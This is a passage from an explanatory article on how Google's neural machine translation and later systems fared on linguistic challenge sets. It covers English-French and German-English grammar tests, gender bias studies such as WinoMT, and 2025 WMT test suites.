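| Verbs that need *faire* ("cooked a big chicken") | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Noun compounds ("meat knife") | 9 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Idioms in their usual form | 6 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
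| Idioms in an altered form | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 41 | 16 | 19 | 23 |

The neural systems' clearest success was in translating "know". French uses *connaître* for being acquainted with something and *savoir* for knowing that something is so. "Paul knows this story" needs *connaît*, but "Paul knows this story is hard to believe" needs *sait que*, so the choice depends on what follows "story". The phrase-based system used *connaît* in both, which makes the longer sentence ungrammatical. Both neural systems correctly translated all five sentences testing "know".

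#### "John misses Mary"

The French for "to miss" a person is *manquer à*, roughly "to be missing to". The missed person becomes the subject, so "John misses Mary" is *Mary manque à John*. All the systems failed on all three test sentences of this kind.

Google translated "Mary sorely misses Jim" as *Mary manque cruellement à Jim*, which means that Jim sorely misses Mary. The French is grammatical and fluent, so a reader who doesn't see the English has no reason to suspect that the meaning is reversed. For "My sister is really missing New York", Google kept the English order without *à* (*Ma sœur manque vraiment New York*), the pattern French uses for missing a train or a target.

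#### "Swim across"

English often puts the manner of a movement in the verb and the path in a preposition, as in "swim across the river". French usually puts the path in the verb and adds the manner separately, so the natural translation is *traverser la rivière à la nage*, "to cross the river by swimming". Google's system produced *nager à travers la rivière*, which copies the English structure and which Isabelle and colleagues do not accept as French.

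Its other failures in this group changed the meaning. "They ran into the room" became *Ils coururent dans la pièce*, which a French reader would normally take to mean that they ran around inside it. In "The man ran out of the park", Google used the right kind of verb (*sortit*, "left") but omitted the running. In the fourth sentence, "John guitared his way to San Francisco", Google invented a French verb, producing *John a guité son chemin*. This can happen because the system builds words out of pieces. The local phrase-based system copied "guitared" unchanged.

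#### Compounds and idioms

French needs a preposition in compounds such as "meat knife". It uses *à* for what an object is for (*couteau à viande*) and *en* for what it is made of (*filtre en métal*). Google got seven of nine right. One of its errors was *filtre à papier* for "paper filter", which would mean a filter for paper.

The phrase-based system handled idioms best because its phrase table stores whole expressions. It got three of the six common idioms right, against two for Google's system and none for the local neural one. It translated "the straw that broke the camel's back" with the French equivalent, about the drop of water that makes a vase overflow, while Google's system translated the straw and the camel word for word. The local neural system's versions of "spilt milk" were minced milk and skimmed milk.

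Google's system translated two idioms correctly, but a small change in wording could make it fail. It translated "It's no use crying over spilt milk" with a suitable French saying, *Ce qui est fait est fait* ("what's done is done"). When the sentence began "It is" instead of "It's", it wrote literally that crying over spilt milk is useless. It also failed on both altered idioms. For example, it translated "The cart has been put before the horse" with a literal cart and horse (*le chariot* and *le cheval*), where the French idiom has a plough and oxen.

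### Sentence patterns

Purely syntactic divergences arise where one language has a sentence pattern that the other lacks or uses differently, whatever the particular words. Google's lead over the local neural system was largest in this category, at 15 sentences out of an overall lead of 18.

| What the sentences test | Sentences | Phrase-based | Local neural | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
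| Tag questions ("didn't she?") | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Stranded prepositions | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Inversion ("Rarely did the dog run") | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Middle voice | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Should" at the start of a condition | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Object pronouns | 5 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Order of numbers ("the first four men") | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Actions on one's own body | 6 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Omitted relative pronouns | 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
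| Total | 38 | 11 | 13 | 28 |

Google made no mistakes on three patterns that defeated or nearly defeated the local systems:

| English | Google Translate | Local neural system |
|---|---|---|
| The guy that she is going out with is handsome. | *Le mec avec qui elle sort est beau.* | *Le mec qu'elle sort avec est beau.* |
| Where is he arriving from? | *D'où vient-il?* | *De quoi s'agit-il?* ("What is it about?") |
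| We should not do that again, should we? | *Nous ne devrions pas recommencer, n'est-ce pas?* | *Nous ne devrions pas le faire encore, si nous?* |
| The girl my friend was talking about is gone. | *La fille dont mon ami parlait est partie.* | *La petite fille de mon ami était révolue.* ("My friend's little girl was over.") |

English can leave a preposition stranded at the end of a clause, as in "that she is going out with". French has to put it at the front of the clause, next to the pronoun (*avec qui*), so the decoder must write *avec* earlier in the sentence than "with" appears in the English. Linguists treat this link between distant positions as a textbook problem, and GNMT handled it correctly six times out of six. But the test sentences are short, with only a few words between the two positions, so the result doesn't show how GNMT would do over longer distances.

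An English tag question repeats the verb and subject of its sentence, so its wording varies ("didn't she?", "should we?", "was she not?"). French can use *n'est-ce pas?* for all of them. The local systems tried to translate the tag word by word.

English can also omit a relative pronoun such as "that" or "whom", as in "the girl my friend was talking about". French requires the pronoun, which here is *dont*. Because *dont* also includes the meaning of "about", Google's system had to add a word missing from the English and leave "about" without a separate translation.

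The system also did well on actions that people perform on their own bodies. French replaces "my" with "the" and usually adds a reflexive pronoun, so "I brushed my teeth" is *Je me suis brossé les dents*, literally "I brushed myself the teeth". The system translated this sentence correctly, along with a similar "he" sentence about washing hands. But with "you" it wrote *Tu as brossé les dents*, leaving out the reflexive pronoun. A person who knew the rule would be unlikely to make this mistake when the subject changed.

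#### Middle voice and other failures

French tends to use a reflexive form, which linguists call the middle voice, for general statements about how people do something. "Soup is eaten with a large spoon" becomes *La soupe se mange avec une grande cuillère* (literally, "soup eats itself with a large spoon"). Google's system kept the English passive in all three test sentences (*La soupe est consommée*). The raters, who were asked whether each translation was correct and natural, rejected all three.

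Google's system correctly translated inversion after a negative adverb in one of three attempts. It translated "Rarely did the dog run" as *Rarement le chien courir*, which leaves the verb in the infinitive. It translated "He did not give it to her" as *Il ne lui a pas donné*, which omits "it". Google's engineers had warned about such omissions at launch.

The phrase-based system did better than Google on conditions that begin with "should", such as "Should he become president", which means "if he became president". The phrase-based system used *si* ("if"), but Google began with *Devrait-il*, which looks like the start of a question. The only other group in which the phrase-based system beat Google was idioms in their usual form.

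### What the yes-or-no questions leave out

Because the raters judged only one point per sentence, some bad translations count as successes. The local neural system translated "The other two guys left without paying" as *Les deux autres gars à gauche sans payer*, "the other two guys on the left without paying". It counted as a success because the sentence tested only the order of "other" and "two", which was right. The same system translated "Hasn't your boss denied you a promotion?" as a well-formed French question that left out the "not". Google's system also benefited when it translated "a nice present" as *un présent gentil*, roughly "a kind present", in a sentence that tested only who gave what to whom.

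Some failures were minor. Google's *La soupe est consommée* is stiff but understandable, yet it counts the same in the scoring as the error by both local systems, which wrote that champagne *est ivre* (is intoxicated). The raters also rejected Google's *Les hommes se regardent* for "The men are watching each other", which is a possible meaning of the French, though it can also mean that the men are looking at themselves.

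None of the questions concerned style, but at least eight of Google's translations use the *passé simple*, a past tense that French speakers mostly encounter in books. For example, "I raised my hand" became *Je levai la main*, which sounds literary. The local systems, trained on public data that includes parliamentary and UN text, generally used the everyday past tense. Google had mined digitized books for translations, so book text in GNMT's training data could explain the difference.

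### How much 108 sentences can show

Most groups contain three sentences, so one changed verdict moves a group's score by 33 percentage points. A system that translated a construction correctly half the time would still fail all three sentences one time in eight, and all four in a group of four one time in sixteen. GNMT's score of 0 of 3 on "miss" therefore doesn't prove that it could never translate the verb. The reversed meaning in *Mary manque cruellement à Jim* is stronger evidence because it shows what went wrong. Six correct stranded prepositions are also stronger evidence than three correct tag questions, since a system that was right half the time would get all six right only once in 64 attempts.

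The sentences in a group also resemble each other, so a group of six provides less evidence than six unrelated sentences would. For example, the two versions of the spilt-milk idiom differ only in an apostrophe and a letter.

The overall ranking is much more secure. On 34 sentences, only one of the two neural systems succeeded, and on 26 of those it was Google's. If the systems were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about three times in 1,000. This calculation treats the sentences as independent, which makes the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is. The ranking also stays the same if the 26 groups of sentences, sorted by construction, all count equally. Google would then score 64 percent, the local neural system 47 and the phrase-based system 27.

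The test probably overstates the gap between neural and phrase-based systems on ordinary text, because Isabelle and colleagues chose their examples partly from their knowledge of what phrase-based systems do badly. GNMT's score of 68 percent also doesn't measure its accuracy on ordinary text, since the researchers picked constructions for their difficulty, without regard to how often people use them. They describe the method as a supplement to tests on real text.

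### Grammar and BLEU

The local systems' BLEU scores on newstest2014 were a poor guide to their results on the challenge set:

| System | BLEU | Challenge set |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase-based | 34.2 | 31% |
| Phrase-based with extra French text | 36.5 | 32% |
| Local neural | 36.9 | 53% |

The extra French text raised the phrase-based system's BLEU score by 2.3 points but its challenge-set score by only one point. The neural system scored just 0.4 BLEU points higher than the improved phrase-based system, but 21 points higher on the challenge set.

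The additional language model was trained on more French, but it still processed only five words at a time, so it could make ordinary sentences smoother without helping the system match a verb to a distant subject. The success rate on word endings stayed at 16 percent. Most sentences in a news test don't contain a stranded preposition or a subject that joins different grammatical persons, so mistakes with these constructions hardly affect the score.

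Three systems are too few to measure a correlation, but they show that two systems with nearly equal BLEU scores can differ greatly in grammar. This matters for GNMT because most comparisons between its design and others rely on BLEU. Isabelle and colleagues don't give a BLEU score for Google Translate.

Language models show a similar mismatch. Hu, Gauthier and colleagues (2020), in *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models*, tested 20 combinations of network type and training-set size on 34 sets of English grammar tests. The models that predicted text best, as measured by perplexity, were not reliably the best at grammar.

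Researchers have since used challenge sets to test whether automatic evaluation metrics detect translation errors, and *ACES* (2022) describes reusing existing sets for this purpose. Interest in such tests grew because newer metrics, which are neural networks, agree better with human judgements than older ones did.

### More data or a deeper network?

Isabelle and colleagues concluded from Google's lead over their local neural system that neural translation is "extremely data hungry". They wrote that, with enough data, it can solve problems often considered extremely difficult, such as stranded prepositions. Elsewhere in the paper they attributed Google's lead to both data and architecture, which is a more defensible explanation.

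This comparison can't separate the effect of training data from the effect of network depth. Google's network had eight layers in its encoder and eight in its decoder, while the other network had one in each. Google's also had more parameters and was trained by a different method. If Google had about 2 billion English-French pairs, as Schuster's slides suggest, its corpus was about 165 times the size of the other system's 12.1 million pairs. Any of these differences could explain Google's extra successes. Isolating the effect of data would require training the same network on both corpora, and isolating the effect of depth would require training both networks on the same corpus. Outside researchers could have trained a deep network on the 12.1 million pairs, but only Google could train a shallow one on its production data.

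Experiments elsewhere suggest that depth could have contributed a good deal. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Recurrent Models with Fast-Forward Connections for Neural Machine Translation*, describe the Baidu system whose English-to-French record GNMT narrowly beat. Their networks have extra links that let the training signal bypass the recurrent part of each layer, much as GNMT's residual connections do. They trained networks of increasing depth on the same 36 million sentence pairs:

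| Encoder layers | Decoder layers | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 32.3 |
| 2 | 2 | 34.7 |
| 5 | 3 | 36.0 |
| 9 | 7 | 37.7 |

Depth added 5.4 points in all. The team's deep system scored 35.9 when trained on a 12-million-pair subset, so losing two thirds of the data lowered the score by at most 1.8 points. Part of that drop may be due to the smaller vocabulary they used with the subset.

This favors depth as an explanation, but not decisively. Baidu's larger dataset is three times the size of its smaller one, whereas Google's is perhaps 165 times the size of the Canadian team's. Britz and colleagues, using other networks and German data, found almost no gain from deeper encoders and little from deeper decoders. All of these experiments also measured BLEU, which barely reflected the challenge-set results.

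Studies of grammar in language models address the question more directly. Hu and colleagues found that the type of network affected how well models handled grammar much more than the amount of training data did. One model trained on sentences with their grammatical structure marked did as well as a plain sequence model trained on about 100 times as much text. But the study did not test depth on its own, and its largest controlled training set had 42 million words and punctuation marks, while the Canadian team's data had 304 million English words.

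The effects of data and network size may also depend on each other. *Quantity doesn't buy quality syntax with neural language models* (2019) reports that more training text improved agreement across a relative clause only in models with larger layers. In "the movie that the guards like has drama", for example, the verb has to match "movie" and not "guards". If translation networks behave the same way, GNMT's successes may have needed both its size and its corpus, and there would be no single answer to how much each contributed.

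In October 2016, before GNMT served French, Isabelle and colleagues tried a 35-sentence version of the challenge set on Google Translate, which then used Google's older phrase-based system for French. It got 4 sentences right, or 11 percent, while their own phrase-based system got 6. A difference of two sentences means little, but Google's system presumably had access to far more text and still showed no advantage. More data doesn't seem to have solved these problems for phrase-based translation, and the results from the local variant with extra French text also suggest this.

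The rise from 11 to 68 percent overstates what GNMT achieved, because the 11 percent covers only 35 of the 108 sentences. Those 35 seem to have been harder, at least for phrase-based systems, since the local phrase-based system scored 17 percent on them and 31 percent on the full set. Isabelle and colleagues don't report GNMT's score on those 35.

Google Translate and the two local systems failed on all 12 sentences testing "miss", manner of movement, the middle voice and altered idioms, so Google's larger corpus and deeper network made no difference there. However, Isabelle and Kuhn (2018), in *A Challenge Set for French → English Machine Translation*, which applies the method in the opposite direction, mention that the rival service DeepL had also done considerably better than Google on the full English-to-French set, but they give no figures.

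## French to English and other languages: later tests of grammar

A difficulty in one direction of translation often disappears in the other. French *savoir* and *connaître* both become "know" in English, so a translator into English doesn't have to choose between them. But *n'est-ce pas?*, which can follow almost any French statement, has to become "didn't she?", "shouldn't we?" or whichever English tag fits the sentence. Isabelle and Kuhn therefore wrote 506 new French sentences instead of reversing the English-to-French test. They ran the sentences through Google Translate and DeepL on 5 October 2017 and again on 16 January 2018.

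Google Translate handled the tested point correctly in 63.6 percent of the sentences in October and 66.2 percent in January. DeepL scored 76.5 and 77.5 percent. Google was still using GNMT on both dates, since Caswell and Liang date its replacement to the year before June 2020, though the French-to-English model may have been one of the multilingual ones. Google's scores are close to the 68 percent it got when translating into French, but the two tests used different sentences, so the scores don't show that the two directions are equally hard.

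### How the French-to-English test works

As in the English-to-French test by Isabelle and colleagues, each short sentence contains one known difficulty and comes with a yes-or-no question about it. The main addition is 199 sentences on 28 small grammatical words and phrases that each have several translations. The preposition *en*, for example, disappears in "a silk scarf" (*un foulard en soie*), but becomes "of" in "a doctor of philosophy" (*docteur en philosophie*) and "on" in "on weekdays" (*en semaine*).

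The judging was less rigorous than for English to French, where three outside raters judged the translations without knowing which system wrote them. This time Isabelle answered all 2,024 questions, Kuhn checked the answers, and they settled their disagreements by discussion. They acknowledged that this was "not optimal" and published their judgments.

The questions also had no "not applicable" option, so a free translation could fail. One system translated *Je le suppose* ("I suppose so") as "I'm guessing", which is natural English but was marked as not translating the pronoun *le* correctly.

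| Type of divergence | Sentences | Google, Oct. 2017 | Google, Jan. 2018 | DeepL, Oct. 2017 | DeepL, Jan. 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morpho-syntactic (pronouns, verb forms) | 43 | 76.7% | 83.7% | 76.7% | 72.1% |
| Lexico-syntactic (words that rearrange the sentence) | 79 | 63.3% | 63.3% | 75.9% | 78.5% |
| Purely syntactic (sentence patterns) | 84 | 70.2% | 66.7% | 79.8% | 79.8% |
| Purely lexical (idioms, grammatical words) | 300 | 60.0% | 64.3% | 75.7% | 77.3% |
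| Overall | 506 | 63.6% | 66.2% | 76.5% | 77.5% |

The lexical row is recalculated from the detailed results because the paper's version repeats the scores for grammatical words alone (64.8 and 66.3 percent for Google). The paper's overall scores are correct.

### Where Google Translate failed

The published percentages for small groups convert into whole sentences:

| What the sentences test | Sentences | Google, Oct. 2017 | Google, Jan. 2018 | DeepL, Jan. 2018 |
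|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument switch (*manquer à*, "to miss") | 5 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Manner of movement (*traverser à la nage*, "swim across") | 6 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Factitives (*faire fondre*, "to melt something") | 13 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| Idioms with a fixed form | 25 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| Idioms with a variable form | 24 | 8 | 14 | 16 |
| Double negation | 20 | 11 | 10 | 13 |
| Tag questions | 4 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
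| Grammatical words | 199 | 129 | 132 | 162 |

Google's lowest January score among the groups in the table was 20 percent, on argument switch. In *Mary manque beaucoup à John* ("John misses Mary a lot"), for example, the two names have to change places in translation. GNMT had also failed on all three such sentences in the other direction. The January test had only five of these sentences, too few for a reliable rate, but the two tests together make it unlikely that GNMT had learned the construction.

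Manner of movement was another weakness in both directions, at 33 percent. When translating from French, the system has to turn the adverbial (*à la nage*) into the English verb and the French verb into a preposition.

The factitive sentences (38.5 percent) use verbs such as *fondre*, "to melt", whose subject in French is the thing that melts. To say that a person melts something, French adds *faire*, "to make", as in *Max a fait fondre la glace*. The English is "Max melted the ice", with no counterpart to *fait*. "Max made the ice melt" would be clumsy but would keep the meaning, so some failures here may be milder than those with *manquer*.

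Mistakes with double negation are more serious. For example, *Ce politicien n'est pas capable de ne pas mentir* means "This politician is not capable of not lying", and dropping one negative turns the criticism into praise. In January, Google translated half of the sentences with double negation correctly.

Fixed idioms, on which GNMT scored 40 percent, include *entre chien et loup*, literally "between dog and wolf", which means "at dusk". Variable idioms can change form, as when "you put the cart before the horse" becomes "the cart was put before the horse". GNMT could not translate the altered version into French in 2016, but by January 2018 it did better on variable idioms than on fixed ones when translating from French to English.

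GNMT handled the middle voice, as in *Ce type de moteur se répare facilement* ("This type of engine can be repaired easily"), much better from French to English than from English to French. It got all three sentences right in January, after getting all three wrong in the other direction. This may be because French has a passive too, so a network translating into French can copy the English passive and still be grammatical. English writers rarely produce a literal copy of the French ("this type of engine repairs itself easily"), so a network translating into English would probably not choose it.

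### What changed in three months

Google translated 13 more sentences correctly in January than in October. Some subgroups improved by a total of 22 sentences, while others declined by a total of 9. Variable idioms accounted for six of the gains. Fixed idioms, tag questions, pronouns placed before the verb, and "support verb" phrases such as *faire campagne* ("to campaign") accounted for two each.

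Google's score fell from 15 to 13 out of 19 on relative clauses, from 4 to 2 out of 5 on repeated words (*beaucoup beaucoup mieux*, "much much better"), and from 2 to 0 out of 3 on *voilà* followed by a length of time, used to say how long something has lasted.

If many verdicts changed in both directions, the net gain of 13 is weaker evidence of progress, because it could be the ordinary effect of retraining a network. Isabelle and Kuhn's summary of the changes also contains slips. They give a relative error reduction of 3.6 percent for Google and 1.3 percent for DeepL, but Google's failures fell from 184 to 171, a reduction of 7.1 percent, and DeepL's fell from 119 to 114, a reduction of 4.2 percent. They also write that Google progressed on lexico-syntactic sentences, but its score on those was 63.3 percent both times.

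### What DeepL's lead shows

In January, DeepL got 57 more sentences right than Google, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Even if the two systems never failed on the same sentence, with 171 failures for Google and 114 for DeepL, two equally good systems would differ that much less than once in a thousand tests.

Over half of DeepL's lead (30 sentences) came from the grammatical words, which make up 39 percent of the set. A test with fewer prepositions would have shown a smaller gap. Google was ahead on the morpho-syntactic sentences, 36 to 31, mainly because DeepL got only three of the seven sentences right in which English needs the present tense for a future event ("Max will leave as soon as you get up").

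DeepL's results show that a 2017 neural system could do better on many of GNMT's weak points, including all five argument switches. The reason is unclear because Isabelle and Kuhn tested both services from the outside and could not compare their networks or training text. DeepL may have had a better design, cleaner sentence pairs, or both. More training text seems a less likely reason, given how much Google had.

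### German and English, before and after the switch

The most direct evidence of what GNMT changed comes from *A Linguistic Evaluation of Rule-Based, Phrase-Based, and Neural MT Engines* (2017). Burchardt, Macketanz and colleagues ran the same sentences through Google Translate in February 2016, when it was phrase-based, and again in November 2016. Google moved German to GNMT in the middle of that November, and the paper labels the later version neural.

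The test had 777 German sentences and 820 English ones, covering more than 100 grammatical phenomena. The team compared each output with a corrected version of Google's old translation, and a professional linguist judged every output that didn't match. Only errors connected with the tested phenomenon counted. The team also ran other systems, including Lucy, a commercial rule-based system that translates with hand-written grammar and dictionaries.

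| German to English | Sentences | Google, phrase-based | Google, neural | Rule-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb tense, aspect and mood | 529 | 59% | 80% | 91% |
| Long-distance links and questions | 66 | 12% | 79% | 62% |
| Multiword expressions | 42 | 14% | 36% | 7% |
| Subordinate clauses | 36 | 22% | 58% | 50% |
| Verb valency (which objects a verb takes) | 32 | 16% | 50% | 44% |
| Names and terminology | 25 | 48% | 48% | 40% |
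| Function words | 19 | 5% | 68% | 21% |
| Ambiguity | 17 | 12% | 35% | 42% |
| Composition (phrasal verbs, compounds) | 11 | 27% | 73% | 55% |
| Overall | 777 | 46% | 73% | 75% |

From English to German, Google rose from 35 to 76 percent, and the rule-based system scored 83.

Verb forms dominate these averages because they make up about two thirds of the German sentences and nearly three quarters of the English ones (about one third of the suite, according to the paper's text). Hand-written rules also do best on verb forms, because a verb table is easy to write down. When verb forms are excluded, Google's score rises from about 18 to 58 percent for German to English and from 19 to 59 for English to German, while the rule-based system gets only 42 and 47.

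The largest gains came where German separates words that belong together. In *Warum hörte Herr Muschler mit dem Streichen auf?*, the verb is *aufhören*, "to stop", but its prefix *auf* comes at the end. Without the prefix, *hören* means "to hear". The old system wrote "Why heard Mr Muschler on with the strike?", while GNMT wrote "Why did Mr. Muschler stop the strike?". GNMT got *Streichen* ("painting") wrong, but the sentence counts as a success because it tests the verb.

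Names and terminology did not improve from German to English. Multiword expressions improved least from English to German, from 21 to 29 percent, a gain of three sentences. The old phrase-based system correctly translated *in den sauren Apfel beißen* as "bite the bullet", while GNMT produced a sentence in which the workers "bite into the acid apple". The only other system to translate the idiom correctly was also phrase-based.

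GNMT also mistranslated a few grammatical constructions that the old phrase-based system had handled. *Ich hätte nicht lesen gedurft* means "I would not have been allowed to read". The phrase-based system translated it perfectly, but GNMT wrote "I should not have read".

The other neural systems, which the researchers trained mostly on public data, scored between 47 and 63 percent from German to English, against 43 for a phrase-based system trained on public data. The simplest neural network was only four points ahead of the phrase-based system, while Google gained 27 points by switching from phrase-based translation to GNMT. A neural design alone therefore doesn't explain GNMT's gain, and either Google's corpus or its deeper network could account for the rest.

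### Gender

GNMT's English-to-French translations used masculine adjectives for women in the sentences with "promise". Two larger studies tested whether Google Translate assigned gender correctly in other languages, and both found that it strongly favoured masculine forms.

#### When the sentence gives the gender

Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, built a test called WinoMT from 3,888 English sentences. In one of them, "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation", "her" refers to the doctor, so a Spanish translation needs *la doctora*, not *el doctor*. Half of the gendered sentences match occupational stereotypes and half go against them.

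Software found the word for the person in each translation and worked out its grammatical gender. Native speakers checked a sample, and the software agreed with them 87 percent of the time, nearly as often as the speakers agreed with each other (90 percent).

| Target language | Google: correct gender | Best of three rivals | Google: gap between stereotypical and other roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 63.6% | 55.2% | 26.7 |
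| German | 59.4% | 74.1% | 12.5 |
| Hebrew | 53.7% | 50.5% | 37.8 |
| Spanish | 53.1% | 59.4% | 21.3 |
| Arabic | 48.5% | 49.8% | 16.1 |
| Italian | 39.6% | 42.4% | 21.5 |
| Ukrainian | 38.4% | 41.3% | 10.8 |
| Russian | 37.7% | 39.7% | 11.4 |

(The rivals were Microsoft, Amazon and SYSTRAN. The last column is a difference in F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines how many cases a system finds with how many of its answers are right.)

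A system that made every person masculine would score about 47 percent. Google scored lower than that in Italian, Ukrainian and Russian, though this may be partly because the software couldn't identify the gender of some words. In all eight languages, Google did better when the role fitted the gender stereotype, and every rival system showed the same pattern.

In one experiment, the researchers added "pretty" before each woman's occupation and "handsome" before each man's. Google's accuracy rose by 10.4 points in Spanish and 11.2 in Russian. So the network could produce the feminine form when a cue stood next to the noun, but often failed to use the gender of a pronoun further away. In "The janitor does not like the baker because she always messes up the kitchen", Google translated "baker" as the masculine *el panadero* but kept the pronoun feminine (*ella*, "she").

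The researchers don't say when they ran their queries, but their paper appeared in June 2019. VentureBeat's *How Google is using emerging AI techniques to improve language translation quality* places the improvements from Google's new models between May 2019 and May 2020, so the researchers were probably testing GNMT. A newer design would not necessarily have helped, because two academic Transformers in the same study scored 49.4 percent for French and 52.5 percent for German, both below Google's scores.

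*Transformer* (Uszkoreit, 2017), Google's announcement of the design, describes two English sentences in which "it" refers to an animal in one and a street in the other. The two nouns have different genders in French. The Transformer translated both pronouns correctly, and the Google Translate model of August 2017 did not. The Transformer's developers chose the pair as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often either system would succeed.

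#### When the sentence gives no gender

Hungarian *ő* can mean "he" or "she", so a translator into English has to guess the pronoun in a sentence like *ő egy ápolónő* ("he or she is a nurse"). Prates, Avelar and Lamb (2018), in *Assessing Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, put 1,019 occupations into such sentences in 12 languages and counted the pronouns in Google's English translations. On average, 58.9 percent of the translations had a male pronoun, 11.8 percent a female one and 15.9 percent a neutral one. They couldn't identify a pronoun in the rest.

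About one in six gendered pronouns was female. In US labor statistics, women's share of jobs in the same occupations averaged 35.9 percent. US figures are only a rough comparison for sentences in Malay or Yoruba, but the difference is large. For science and engineering jobs, 71.6 percent of the pronouns were male and 4.2 percent female. The share of female pronouns varied widely by language, with 34.3 percent for Hungarian and none for Japanese.

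Prates and colleagues date their experiments to April 2018 in one place and August 2018 in another. GNMT was in use on both dates and already covered 97 languages. In December 2018, Google began showing both a feminine and a masculine translation for some inputs. This addresses sentences that leave the gender open, but not the WinoMT sentences, where only one answer is correct.

### The same problems in 2025 and 2026

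Google has since replaced the system these scores describe, and translation has improved a great deal. Ordinary news text has become a weak test of the remaining problems. *North Small Translate* (2026), which describes a translation model from the company Cohere, reports a study in which people marked errors in one system's output on two WMT test sets. The paper calls the 2024 set "nearly solved" for languages with plenty of data and reports that the 2026 set was considerably harder. The comparison is approximate because the annotators and some details of the procedure differed between the two tests.

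Test suites of difficult sentences remain useful for this reason, and WMT (2026) ran a task for them for the eighth consecutive year. The closest match to the GNMT tests comes from the same German research centre as Burchardt's. In *Fine-Grained Evaluation of English-Russian MT in 2025*, Manakhimova, Kulinovskaya and colleagues (2025) tested ten of the best systems at WMT's 2025 conference, including Google's Gemini-based entry, on 465 English sentences.

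| Phenomenon | GNMT | Ten systems of 2025, average | Google's 2025 entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idioms | 24 of 49 (French to English, 2018) | 83.8% of 13 | 11 of 13 |
| Who does what to whom | 1 of 5 (French to English, 2018) | 50.0% of 11 | 7 of 11 |
| Reference of pronouns and nouns | No comparable count | 90.7% of 14 | 13 of 14 |
| Tag questions | 2 of 4 (French to English, 2018) | 99.2% of 12 | 12 of 12 |
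| All sentences | 66.2% of 506 (French to English, 2018) | 89.9% of 465 | 91.8% |

The languages and sentences differ between the columns, and Manakhimova and colleagues graded to the standard of university courses for professional translators, rejecting some translations that were grammatical but too literal. This stricter grading suggests that the real improvement is larger than the table shows.

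**Idioms.** The ten systems scored from 61.5 to 100 percent, with two getting all 13 right. Verbal expressions of several words were harder, at 70.8 percent. *Evaluating the Impact of Verbal Multiword Expressions on Machine Translation* (Liu, Ghosh and Jiang, 2025) found that verbal idioms and similar expressions still lower translation quality. The study checked this against human ratings of the four best WMT systems for each year and language pair from 2017 to 2024, and traced the loss mainly to the expressions themselves, not to the difficulty of the sentences around them.

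The category in the Russian test closest to argument switch is "semantic roles", on which even the best systems got only 7 of 11 right. The match is loose, because the researchers print no examples from that category and English "miss" poses a different problem in Russian than in French. For French, DeepL's score of five out of five in January 2018 is better evidence that the construction could be translated correctly.

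The Russian test includes a sentence about manner of movement, "They shuddered home under the hailstorm". A good translation had them trudging home under the hail, shivering with cold, which moves the shuddering out of the main verb much as French does. A weaker one had them returning home trembling, in awkward Russian.

**Gender.** Russian past-tense verbs agree with their subject, so "I bought" needs a masculine or feminine ending even when the English gives no clue. In 2025, systems consistently wrote both endings for the first time in this series of tests, as in *купил(а)*, with 33 of the 42 systems at the conference doing so. Some, including Google's entry, also used feminine names of professions for women. These observations come from the annotation, not WinoMT scores, so they don't show how often a 2025 system would get the doctor's gender right. *GENDER1PERSON* (Popović and Lapshinova-Koltunski,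 2025), a test suite at the same conference, used 1,000 Amazon product reviews to measure whether systems make the writer a man or a woman in Russian and Serbian.
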